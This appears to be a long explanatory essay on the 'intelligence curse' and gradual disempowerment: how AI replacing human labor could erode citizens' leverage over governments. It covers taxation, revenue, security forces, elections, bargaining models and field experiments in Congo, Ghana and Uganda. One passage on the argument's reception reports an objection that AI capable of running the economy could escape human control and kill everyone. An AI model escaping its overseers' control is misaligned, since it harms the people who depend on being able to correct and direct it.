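# Loss of citizen leverage when human labor becomes economically unnecessary

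## How citizens come to have leverage over a state

Governments depend on their citizens, who pay taxes, do the work that keeps the economy and the administration running, serve in the army and the police, and in democracies decide who holds office. Many historians and political scientists have long seen this dependence as a main reason why rulers give ordinary people schools, legal rights and a say in government, since rulers who refuse may lose something they need. A state that could use artificial intelligence (AI) to get its output, revenue and security without much help from its citizens would have less reason to serve them. This argument is known as the intelligence curse.

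*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. It adds that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

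Leverage is the ability to make a government or an elite give something up because it would lose more by refusing. A disliked group that runs the ports may therefore have plenty of leverage, while a popular cause has none if the ruler loses nothing by ignoring it. Leverage also belongs to particular groups rather than to "the people" as a whole. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, give the example of Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments preyed on the general population but accommodated industries that used sophisticated technology and highly skilled people, who could take their skills elsewhere.

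### Where leverage comes from

The most obvious source of citizens' leverage is the state's need for revenue. A government that taxes millions of wages and purchases needs people to keep earning, buying and reporting honestly, and Kulveit and colleagues note that even routine tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance. Rulers have not always secured that compliance easily. In *No Taxation Without Administration*, Slantchev and Kravitz (2018) observe that attempts to raise taxes once caused frequent revolts, and that taxes later rose dramatically while violent resistance all but disappeared. They explain this pattern with a crown that no institution constrains but that lacks information about its subjects' wealth, so the later calm does not necessarily mean that taxpayers had won a good bargain. If they are right, taxpayers' leverage came partly from their ability to hide wealth,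 and a state with better records needs to bargain less.

Some government revenue hardly involves citizens. Economists use the word "rent" for income above what it takes to get something produced. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $20 to produce, including a normal return for investors, the other $50 is rent. A government that owns the oil can fund itself from this rent with a small workforce and foreign customers. States that fund themselves mainly in this way, called rentier states, are the closest existing approximation to a state that doesn't need its citizens' work.

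Labor gives citizens leverage apart from the taxes on it. The labor share is the part of national income that pays for work; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. In the United States, the labor share has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Its size matters politically because of who receives it. Nobody can accumulate brains, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes, but a few people can own most of the capital, and even fewer can own most of the AI services. When income moves from labor to capital, it usually moves from many people to few, and fewer people can hurt the economy by refusing to cooperate.

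*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows how labor's share of a country's income could fall while its jobs figures look healthy. The paper models AI as widening the set of tasks that capital can do in place of labor. The workforce in the model is fixed and wages adjust until everyone has a job, so tasks and income shift to capital while the number of people employed stays the same. Full employment is an assumption of the model, not a forecast.

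The labor share is only a rough guide to how much disruption workers can cause. In an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, the sociologist Frances Fox Piven gives the example of maids and nannies. They earn little, but if they stay home, so do some of the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them, and the disruption spreads from there. This power comes from a person's place in a chain of people who depend on one another, so a small group in a critical position can keep its leverage long after machines have taken over most other work, and lose it abruptly when machines take over its work too.

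Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which soldiers and police officers restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security forces, and will until surveillance systems and autonomous weapons can replace them.

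Citizens also have leverage over a state because they can threaten to revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) builds on models in which elites redistribute only as much income as they must to prevent a revolution. Ova illustrates this with the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). In 2019, the coefficient before taxes and transfers was almost identical in the United States (0.505), the United Kingdom (0.508) and Finland (0.512). After taxes and transfers, it was 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. These figures show that governments have a lot of choice in how much they redistribute. They are weak evidence that fear of revolution determines that choice, since it seems unlikely that Finland's elite is closer to being overthrown than America's. The threat is also intermittent. In Ova's model, people revolt only after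 a sharp drop in living standards, and they get used to their losses, so the opportunity for revolt lasts only roughly four to nine years.

Rulers who make concessions in a bad year can withdraw them in a good one, and models of franchise extension treat the vote as a way to make such concessions last. Unlike the sources of leverage above, a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. This is the best reason to expect democracies to cope better than dictatorships with the loss of work. But the right to vote is not enough by itself. In *Polyarchy*, Dahl (1971) distinguished how many people may take part in politics from how freely anyone may oppose the government. The Soviet Union had universal suffrage but permitted almost no opposition, while Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had vigorous opposition but a tiny electorate. Votes give citizens leverage when broad participation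 is combined with freedom to oppose the government, along with the free organizations, independent sources of information and fair counts that opposition needs.

### What a government will concede

Suppose that citizens want a public health service and threaten to stop working, paying or obeying until they get one. Collective refusal of this sort is noncooperation. The government has three options:

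- It can concede, and pay for the health service.
- It can refuse and sit the noncooperation out, at the price of lost output, lost taxes and disorder.
- It can refuse and suppress the noncooperation. This costs police pay, damage, the risk that troops change sides, and whatever output is still missing because frightened people work badly.

A government that looks only at costs will pick the cheapest. So it concedes only if the demand costs no more than either way of refusing, and the ceiling on what citizens can get is the smaller of the two refusal costs. With N for the cost of enduring noncooperation and S for the cost of suppressing it,

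greatest concession = min(N, S).

In a hypothetical country, a strike would cost the government $20 billion a year (N), and ending the strike would cost it $12 billion a year (S). By threatening to strike, citizens could obtain concessions worth up to $12 billion a year. They could get a health service that costs $10 billion but not one that costs $15 billion, because the government would spend less by ending the strike.

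Now automation allows firms and ministries to run with very few people, and N drops to 3. The demand for 10 fails because the government can let people strike. The ceiling is now 3, even though the government has passed no repressive laws and hired no extra police.

If work stays as it was, with N at its original 20, but cheap surveillance lowers S to 3, the ceiling is again 3. A population can be indispensable to the economy and still lose its leverage if forcing it back to work costs the state little. Forecasts about jobs therefore cover only one of the two ways citizens can lose leverage.

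Where there are elections, a government that refuses also risks losing office. If it values staying in power at 30 and expects refusal to raise its chance of defeat by 20 percentage points, refusing adds 6 to its expected loss, whether it waits out the strike or breaks it. This raises the ceiling in the automated country from 3 to 9. But if the government could rig the count at a loss of only 2, it would do that instead, and the ceiling would be 5. Rigging an election requires cooperative officials, judges and police, and a public that tolerates it, so the protection that votes offer depends partly on the other sources of leverage.

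| Invented case | Cost of enduring noncooperation | Cost of suppressing it | Most the government concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Automation | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Cheap suppression, no automation | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Automation with an honest election | 9 | 18 | 9 |

Leverage need not decline in step with automation, because only the smaller cost sets the ceiling. Without an election, N can fall from 20 to 12 without reducing what citizens can demand. Below 12, each further fall lowers what they can demand by the same amount. Someone who saw only the fall from 20 to 12 would conclude that automation doesn't threaten leverage. For the same reason, a protection can be useless. Once N is 3, doubling the cost of suppression from 12 to 24 leaves the ceiling at 3.

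This reasoning extends Dahl's account of when governments tolerate their opponents and when they suppress them. Dahl proposed as axioms that a government is more likely to tolerate opponents the less it would lose by tolerating them and the more it would lose by suppressing them, and that political competition has its best chance where the government would lose much more by suppression than by toleration. The argument here adds a third option, ignoring opponents, and automation reduces what a government loses by doing so.

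All this assumes that citizens would carry out their threat. Clark and colleagues work out when they would. In their game, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. She can accept the loss, for a payoff of 0. She can exit, which includes emigrating, moving money or working less, for a payoff of E. Or she can protest, at a cost to herself, and the government then either gives in or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between exiting and accepting the loss. The government gains L from keeping her loyal.

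Reasoning backward from her last choice gives the solution. If E is zero or less, she will never withdraw, and the government knows it, so her protest carries no threat. If E is positive, she will withdraw unless the government gives way, which it does only if the L it would lose is greater than the 1 it took. She therefore has leverage only if she has somewhere better to go and the government needs her. Automation plausibly weakens both conditions, though Clark and colleagues were not writing about AI. L falls as the state finds less use for her work, and E falls if no employer anywhere wants her skills.

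The game assumes that people are already able to act together, but in practice protests often fail because they can't. It may also overstate the importance of exit, since people who cannot leave have a stronger motive to organize and fight where they are.

Counting protests is an unreliable way to measure citizens' leverage. When Clark and colleagues let the government in their model decide at the outset whether to take the benefit, a government that depends on citizens with a good exit leaves them alone, so those citizens never need to protest. Powerless citizens do not protest either, because it would be pointless. East Germany's rulers depended on their citizens, and had built the Berlin Wall in 1961 for that reason, but the country looked stable for decades and observers thought the rulers had little need of popular support. When the Hungarian border with Austria opened in May 1989, East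 Germans suddenly had a way out, and the loyal population filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. The regime gave way and opened the Wall.

### Being well off without having leverage

People can live well without having leverage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future of "relative disempowerment", in which labor's share of income tends toward zero and people lose their influence over economic decisions, but stay rich in absolute terms through what they own or what the state pays them. The reverse is also possible, as with Piven's nannies, who have leverage but live badly.

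The distinction matters most for transfers, meaning money or services that a government gives people without requiring work in return. A transfer improves its recipients' lives but gives them nothing to withhold from the government. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a model of competing firms that automate, finds that a universal basic income raises minimum living standards but does not change the incentive to automate. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that becomes the main distributor of AI-generated wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens. People who own wealth do have something to withhold, at least when they can move it. Clark and colleagues argue that governments of every party accommodate owners of mobile capital, usually without those owners having to make demands, because they can invest elsewhere.

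Leverage matters even to people who are comfortable. In the invented country, when N falls to 3, the government may keep running the health service that costs 10, out of habit or conviction or because the courts require it. But citizens could now force it to pay only 3 of the 10. The other 7 depends on the government's goodwill, or on institutions that it may now find easier to weaken. This is also a reason to pass reforms early. *Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on AI and argues that it should become law before governments lose their incentive to pass it. If the bargaining logic is right, the same holds for any protection that a government has to be pushed into.

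The first step in assessing a particular country is to identify which sources of leverage its citizens rely on. A state that taxes wages and drafts soldiers needs its citizens in different ways from one that sells gas and hires foreign guards, and in either state, the government may already find it easier to suppress citizens than to concede to them. Each source of leverage has to be assessed separately, because AI may replace clerks long before it replaces riot police, and may never replace voters. Protections should be chosen last, because the choice depends on what restrains the government now and which restraint is about to weaken.

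## The argument that AI removes the reasons to serve citizens

The idea of the intelligence curse began with an essay about money that the writer Rudolf Laine published on December 28, 2024. Laine argued that, contrary to the common view, money will matter more after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Money is now surprisingly bad at buying talent, because talented people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognize them, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. With AGI, anyone who can afford the computers could run as many copies of a star researcher as they like. Money would therefore buy more than ever, and people who have only their work to offer would lose their main source of power. Laine's main worry was that whoever owned capital at the start would stay on top permanently. He worried less about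 poverty, because a rich enough economy could pay everyone a basic income.

In a January 2025 blog post, *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago named the problem and predicted a bleaker outcome. He compared AGI to oil because it is expensive to develop, a few companies and states control it, and those who earn from it have little need of anyone else. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The political resource curse is a separate claim that such wealth makes governments less accountable. Drago expected AGI to have the same economic effect on countries that now depend on their people's work, leaving most people struggling to meet basic needs. He put the chance of AGI within twenty years above 90%, and assumed that the outcome would be locked in one to five years after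 AI became better and cheaper than people at most work. He offered no evidence for the one-to-five-year figure, which matters for deciding how soon to act.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays published in April, combines the two arguments. It adds some history, a program of remedies, and an account of how firms would automate, starting with a freeze on entry-level hiring and moving up through layoffs to senior management. The series softens the claim in Drago's post that rentier states leave nearly everyone in abject poverty "in most cases", changing "most" to "many". But it also drops Laine's supposition that a basic income was in place and nobody was starving.

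### Why powerful actors care about people

Drago and Laine give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring them a return on investment through taxes or profits, and can use votes or credible threats to affect whether these institutions stay in power.

A government that lives off taxes on wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it has reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts even if no one threatens it. Companies also compete for skilled staff, which is why some in Silicon Valley do their employees' laundry. If AI does an engineer's job for less, training another engineer brings in no extra tax. Drago and Laine apply this argument even to jobs that people would rather leave to humans. Parents may well still want human teachers, but the government would have no economic reason to fund the school.

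Losing these reasons to serve citizens would make the loss of leverage worse, because citizens would need leverage for things they used to get without it. Suppose that in the previous section's invented country, schools cost the government $10 billion a year and eventually bring in $14 billion of extra tax. The government builds them without any pressure. If AI cuts the extra tax to $2 billion, the schools become a net cost of $8 billion, and citizens have to force the government to keep them open. But automation has also cut the most they can force it to concede from $12 billion to $3 billion.

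Citizens can threaten a leader's hold on power through strikes, revolts and votes, and AI does not weaken all three in the same way. Strikes matter less when machines do the work. Drago and Laine expect that governments will use AI to spot nearly every serious threat, and that cheap autonomous drones will make armed uprisings hopeless. Automation does not take away anyone's vote, but Drago and Laine argue that the new incentives would pull states toward authoritarian rule. That is a prediction about what leaders would do with their opportunities, so it needs separate evidence.

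Proponents of this argument say that competition between states would discourage even a rich government from being generous. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind a rival that put the money into more AI. This seems right for two closely matched rivals, but it depends on how much the basic income costs relative to national income. If national income grew tenfold, a basic income that would take 20% of it today would take 2%, and few governments would fall behind a rival by spending that much.

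One of their illustrations of neglect is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, despite untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion. This is a poor test of the argument because, in the passage they quote, the World Bank blames conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule, and because unmined minerals do not free a government from needing taxpayers.

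### How institutions could drift without anyone seeking power

Kulveit and colleagues published their account of gradual disempowerment in January 2025. They use "explicit alignment" for the deliberate control people have over institutions, for example through voting. They use "implicit alignment" for the way institutions serve people because they need them. They think societies have stayed aligned with human interests only because of this need, so they do not expect elections and laws to work as well without it.

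The argument applies to the state's taxes, security forces and legal system. A state that taxes mainly AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Automating the security forces removes the restraint that human soldiers and police officers provide. If AI takes over writing, interpreting and enforcing the law, the law may become too complex for people to understand or contest, even if their formal rights stay the same.

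Relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have little say, could become absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. For example, a citizen might at first have a generous state pension and a vote that changes nothing. The state might later end the pension because it has other uses for the money and nobody can stop it.

Drago and Laine think human elites will probably stay in charge, at least for a while, and neglect everyone else because they gain nothing by helping. In the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, decision-makers who keep people involved lose out to those who don't, and companies that profit from automation use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in its favor. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously or trying to seize power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Kulveit's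 co-author David Duvenaud imagines a society in which the resources that keep one human alive could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior. Supporting "legacy" humans might then look irresponsible.

The difference affects which protections would work. Limiting the power of selfish elites or replacing them with better people would help if they are the problem, but if the problem is competition, a well-meaning government that acts alone may only lose ground to others. The two accounts overlap, since Drago and Laine also rely on competition between states and imagine some firms eventually running without human employees.

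In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, from the same month, the economist Carvalho (2025) similarly argues that owners of capital, skilled people and laborers have depended on one another throughout history, and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income. But Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an extreme outcome that may well be unlikely, whereas Drago calls it the default. Both describe nearly the same mechanism, so a reader can accept it without sharing Drago's confidence in the outcome.

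### How others received the argument

When the joint series appeared on the forum LessWrong, commenters on *The Intelligence Curse* doubted the standard story of the resource curse and said flatly that the scenario was implausible. A more fundamental objection was that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control and might kill everyone, so unemployment was the wrong thing to worry about. If that is correct, the intelligence curse can only operate while AI can replace most workers but still does what its owners want.

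Others take that period seriously. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats it as a second phase, in which people have learned to make AI do as they intend but still have to keep control of a world where it outcompetes them at nearly everything. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully served whoever operated it. Duvenaud put the probability of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. This is a personal judgment about many dangers combined, not an estimate of how likely governments are to abandon their citizens.

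The idea still spread quickly. A version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper appeared at a major conference, the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expert views, included Drago and Laine's hypothesis in its discussion of unemployment and concentrated wealth. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* covered gradual disempowerment for a general audience.

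Some supporters make the argument more crudely. *Position*, the 2026 paper that proposes a token tax, repeats the comparison with rentier states and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, and Drago and Laine themselves cite Oman's rapid fall in child mortality.

### The argument in four premises

Stripped of its analogies, the argument has four premises:

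1. AI will replace most human labor.
2. Governments will then get their revenue from a few sources, such as the companies that own the AI.
3. Governments treat people well mainly because they depend on them, and only secondarily because of values or law.
4. No other check, such as voting or the fear of revolt, will be enough once that dependence is gone.

If all four premises are true, governments will stop serving citizens they no longer need. The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%.

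If wages and labor's share of income, not just job numbers, held up in occupations where AI already does the work well and cheaply, that would be evidence against the premise that AI replaces most labor. Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions and skeptical managers could slow automation, and that it will reach some jobs well before others. They also quote researcher Matthew Barnett's guess that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045. The premise could be true without wages falling that far, since a government might lose interest in workers long before then.

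Drago and Laine's own indicator for revenue is the share that comes from corporate taxes, which in 2022 was 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They would conclude that the curse was taking hold if government revenue came to look more like that of Norway, which gets about 30% from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. But Norwegians are among the best-treated citizens in the world, so this indicator can show only that revenue is concentrated, not that a government has stopped caring about its citizens. The premise about revenue would fail if taxes on spending, property and many different firms still provided most revenue after wages had shrunk.

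The concentration of AI in a few hands may also matter less than it seems. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, blames this concentration and argues for making AI available to everyone. In Carvalho's account, however, the mutual dependence between elites and workers would end even if AI companies faced strong competition. A thousand firms with robots would need workers no more than ten would, although a government would find it harder to rely on taxes from a thousand firms without bargaining with them.

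Most of the disagreement is about the premise about dependence. Drago and Laine list three causes of states' growing concern for people over the past few centuries: moral and political change since the Enlightenment, the wealth and technology to help, and the incentives described above. They expect AI to increase wealth but are unsure how it will affect moral attitudes. Their pessimism therefore depends on incentives having been the main cause.

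Drago and Laine support this with a historical example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron allowed states to arm a large part of the population, after which power spread and economic inequality fell. The example comes from research by McInnes and colleagues on how competition between states limits the kinds of society that can survive. It is good evidence that military and economic usefulness shapes societies over centuries. It is much weaker evidence about the next twenty years, and Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions are slow to change. The best evidence against the premise would be a government that stopped needing its people's taxes or military service and went on treating them as well as before. Support for people with severe disabilities is suggestive, but they have relatives who work and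 vote, so governments may still have a practical reason to provide it.

Drago and Laine concede most on the premise that no other check is enough. Drago wrote that elections could overcome the curse in healthy democracies, though he thought governments were not ready. The series cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic escaped the damage. For strong democracies, then, the claim is a warning about something voters may be able to prevent. Drago and Laine expect the curse to prevail in autocracies with labor-replacing AI. Rulers who buy off a restless population can go back to repressing it later, and AI makes repression easier.

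*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make autocracies less secure in the long run, because rulers cannot frighten an autonomous AI or inspire its loyalty, and will face more citizens who are redundant and disaffected. Neither point necessarily helps citizens. An AI that ignores a dictator may ignore everyone else too, and disaffected people threaten a regime only if they can organize and have some way to hurt it. Stronger evidence against the premise would be a state that had little need of its citizens' work or taxes, but where voters or courts had still forced it to give up something valuable. Norway is the obvious candidate, but it was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and many of the countries that will use AI are neither stable nor democratic.

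## Testing whether taxation makes governments answer to citizens

The claim that governments treat people well because they need them is best developed for taxes. In a fiscal contract, rulers grant representation or services, and taxpayers pay their taxes in return. The theory comes mainly from European history. In this century, researchers have also tested it with experiments and data from many countries, with mixed results.

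### Why a ruler would bargain

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, consider a government that wants revenue and taxpayers who can put some of their property out of its reach. The government may collect more by adopting policies the taxpayers like than by just demanding money. Taxpayers can get a better bargain when their property is easier to move.

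A simplified example shows how this works. Landowners and merchants each earn 100 a year, and the tax rate is 30%. Land stays where it is, so the landowners pay 30 whatever the government does. If the government ignores the merchants, they hide or move 60 of their 100, and it collects 30% of the remaining 40, which is 12. If it adopts the trade policy they want, they move only 10, and it collects 27. Listening to the merchants is worth 15 a year to the government, and listening to the landowners is worth nothing. In general, the revenue a government gains by giving a group its way is

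t × (B₁ − B₀),

where t is the tax rate, B₁ is the income the group leaves within reach when it gets its way, and B₀ is the income it leaves within reach when it doesn't. The group's total tax bill does not matter. If the landowners earned 300 instead of 100, they would pay more than three-quarters of all taxes and still have no say.

The theory does not predict that every taxpayer will get a voice. Bates and Lien write that "specific fractions of the private sector" can gain control over policy, and they trace both the origins and the limits of political democracy to this. Most employees today are more like the landowners than the merchants, since employers in many countries deduct income tax before paying wages, and few people emigrate over a policy. Employees can still work less, strike or vote, but paying most of the taxes is weak evidence that they have leverage as taxpayers. If AI firms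 that could move abroad paid most of the tax instead, those firms would have the bargaining power.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives a different reason for the bargain. It argues that the English crown accepted limits on its power after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because lenders had little reason to trust an unconstrained ruler. Kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and had broken the terms. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and met regularly, so the crown could no longer change the terms alone. Lenders then supplied far more money, at falling interest rates. A ruler whose income doesn't depend on anyone's trust lacks this reason to give up power.

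In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly argues that European rulers took resources from their subjects to pay for wars, the subjects resisted, and some of the concessions rulers made to end the resistance became lasting rights and institutions. He describes many states that emerged from decolonization as an exception. They got their weapons and military training from foreign powers, so their rulers never had to make these bargains at home, and their armies faced few restraints. These states may be a closer precedent for a government with automated security forces than early modern Europe is, because their rulers also got military power without first winning the cooperation of their people.

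Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) gives ordinary taxpayers a larger role. Levi calls tax compliance "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay but know that the state may punish them if they don't. They pay more willingly when the government keeps its promises and they believe that others are paying too. A government that loses this goodwill has to spend more on inspectors and courts to raise the same amount. This gives leverage even to people who can't move their property, as long as the state collects from millions of them. Their goodwill would matter much less to a state that collected from a handful of companies.

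### Objections from history

England is the standard example for the theory, but its Parliament represented few of the people who paid taxes. Eighteenth-century Britain raised most of its revenue from customs duties and from excises on everyday goods such as beer, salt and soap. People without a vote bore much of this burden, under laws passed by a Parliament of property owners.

The people who resisted taxes most fiercely didn't get the seats in representative assemblies either. Slantchev and Kravitz point out that peasants and the urban poor carried out the vast majority of violent resistance, while elites stayed rich and princes went broke. When a crown could borrow only at ruinous rates, the estates (the assemblies of privileged groups) and urban elites could borrow cheaply in their own names and lend the money to the crown at a profit. This fits Bates and Lien well, because peasants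 could riot but couldn't move their fields elsewhere, and the crown needed wealth that it could neither see nor easily seize.

Some states taxed heavily for a long time without granting representation. France fought one expensive war after another between 1615 and 1789, yet the Estates-General, the assembly that might have bargained over taxes, did not meet in that time. The king finally summoned it because the treasury was failing, so the bargain the theory predicts did come, but more than 170 years late. More recently, dictatorships in the 1970s and 1980s collected about as much tax as democracies, after allowing for other differences between the countries. A need for taxes evidently doesn't force a government to share power within any useful period of time.

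Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, goes further, arguing that representation emerged where the state was already strong, not where weak kings were short of money. On this account, representation began as a legal obligation rather than a right, and England's crucial feature was that the crown could make even its most powerful subjects pay. Boucoyannis's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network describes England in the 1200s, when Parliament was taking shape, in terms that would make most readers think of a repressive modern dictatorship. An earlier paper by Boucoyannis, *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation* (2013), argues that Americans won representation by overthrowing British rule, not by making their taxes conditional on it.

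The disagreement affects which dangers to look for when assessing a country. If Bates and Lien are right, the danger is that a government finds revenue it can collect without anyone's cooperation. If Boucoyannis is right, a government too weak to tax its richest people is at least as dangerous, because those people then have no stake in making shared institutions work. Both could happen in the same country. Neither account is very reassuring for ordinary people, whose representation mostly came later and for additional reasons. Silve argues in *Democratic spillovers* that elite representation led to democratization only where representative bodies spoke for the owners of the more mobile asset. In Latin America, concentrated wealth instead favored informal ties between large property owners and autocratic governments.

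### Taxes alone, and taxes compared with services

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, tested two versions of the theory that people often confuse, using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The data supported the claim that governments become more democratic when taxes rise relative to the services people get in return, but not the claim that they become more democratic when they take a larger share of income in taxes.

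If two governments each take 20% of national income in taxes, and one returns services worth 20% while the other returns services worth 10%, only the second is overcharging. In Ross's account, its citizens turn to democracy to get better value, not necessarily to pay less. The finding also implies that a government able to fund good schools and clinics while taxing people very little would face less pressure to democratize, because its citizens would receive services worth much more than they paid in taxes.

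This country-level evidence can't establish that the price of government caused the change, because an economic crisis can raise taxes, wreck services and bring down a dictator all at once. The cross-country studies of oil revenue have a similar problem. Ross's results also concern the final outcome, democracy, and provide little evidence about the steps leading to it. Experiments can isolate one of those steps by testing whether taxing people makes them demand more.

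### A new property tax in a Congolese city

In 2015 the Democratic Republic of the Congo split its 11 provinces into 26, and the provincial government based in the city of Kananga lost a territory rich in diamonds. Its revenue fell by 40%, according to the finance minister. The governor therefore turned to a property tax that had long been law but that almost nobody paid. This was the resource curse in reverse on a small scale, since losing resource income led the government to seek more tax from its citizens.

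Weigel used the campaign as an experiment in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). The government randomly chose 253 of Kananga's 431 neighborhoods for its collectors to visit in 2016. Violence later kept surveyors out of one district, and four neighborhoods had no homes to survey, which left 356 for the analysis. In the chosen neighborhoods, collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for the median household. Elsewhere, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay. One in five properties in both groups received a flier about the campaign, so that merely hearing about the tax would not explain any difference between the groups.

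Compliance was 0.1% in the neighborhoods without collectors and 11.6% in those with them. To measure whether people also demanded more of a say, Weigel worked with the government to offer residents two ways to take part. They could attend a town hall meeting with senior officials, or fill in an anonymous evaluation of the government and carry it to a locked box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting transport and lost time. People in the taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to do at least one, an increase of 31%. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

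People on the tax register were more likely to take part, especially those who were registered but hadn't paid. Those who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who hadn't, so a feeling of entitlement from paying doesn't seem to explain participation. It looks like bargaining. Most comments at the meetings asked for public services or a more inclusive government in exchange for paying in future, and one person, after complaining about erosion, asked, "so why should we pay?"

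Still, some people who had already paid turned up, even though they could no longer threaten to withhold that year's tax. The campaign also convinced residents that the government was more capable and was losing less money, which could have made taking part seem more worthwhile. Weigel concludes that bargaining fits the evidence best but probably doesn't fully explain it.

This is good evidence that a tax can cause political demands, though the circumstances were unusually favorable. For most residents, it was the first time the state had asked them for a formal tax. On the website of ICTD, a research center that studies tax in developing countries, Weigel and Elie Kabue Ngindu note that the tax was highly visible and went to a government in the same city. They don't know whether the effect lasts once people get used to paying. Participation was also uneven, since three-quarters of those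 at the town halls were men.

### Equal demands over taxes, oil and aid

If people demand good government because they pay taxes, they should care less about public money that they didn't pay in. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On Revenues and Accountability* with 3,653 people in Ghana and 3,186 in Uganda. Interviewers told each person that a large sum, at least 2.1 billion cedis in Ghana or 5 trillion shillings in Uganda, was coming in the next few years. The source they named was chosen at random from tax on wages and purchases, oil revenue, foreign aid to the government and foreign aid to nongovernmental organizations. The amount was the same whichever source they named.

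People could then sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, or give part of their payment for the interview to a watchdog group. About half in each country signed the petition in their own name, and 48% of Ghanaians and 57.5% of Ugandans donated. But when the money went to the government, people were no more likely to act over taxes than over oil or aid. The estimates were precise enough to make a large difference unlikely, and the result held for both people who paid income tax and those who didn't.

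A similar test on about 500 current and former members of parliament had the same result. The members did not think that tax money was more likely than oil money to benefit the public, or that they had more influence over it. If voters watched taxes more closely than oil money, these politicians should have noticed.

This result differs from Weigel's, but the two experiments changed different things. In Kananga, a collector came to the door and asked for money, whereas in Ghana and Uganda an interviewer read out a statement about future revenue and nobody paid anything new. About 70% of respondents could later recall where the money was supposed to come from, and those told about taxes remembered less often. The Ghana and Uganda results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people are indifferent to money from oil and aid, but weaker evidence about how people react to an actual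 tax bill.

The kind of tax may matter too. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), suggests that value-added taxes, which shops build into their prices, hide how much people pay. In a separate paper on these taxes, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) found in cross-country data that taxation is linked to accountability mainly when the taxes are direct, such as those on income and property. This would explain why a $2 bill brought to the door could rouse people who had been paying hidden taxes for years.

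### Feeling that public money is yours

The 2019 article also suggests that Ghanaians and Ugandans already regard all public money as theirs. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, tested this idea with a game in Kampala, Uganda's capital. One player, the leader, divides a fund of 10 units between a salary and another player, the citizen. In the tax version, the citizen earns 10 units and pays 5 in tax, which the experimenters double to create the fund. In the other versions, the citizen earns 5 and pays nothing, and the fund comes from oil, aid or an unspecified grant. The citizen names the smallest share they will accept. If the leader offers less, the citizen pays 1 unit to make the leader lose 4. Since the players meet only once, punishing the leader brings the citizen no money.

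Paying the tax raised the share that citizens insisted on by 0.42 units. In further experiments nobody paid tax, and the experimenters told some citizens that 5 units of the oil or aid money were their share. That raised the share they insisted on by 0.44 units for oil and 0.40 for aid, about as much as the tax did. A vaguer statement, that oil money is meant to belong to all Ugandans, made no difference.

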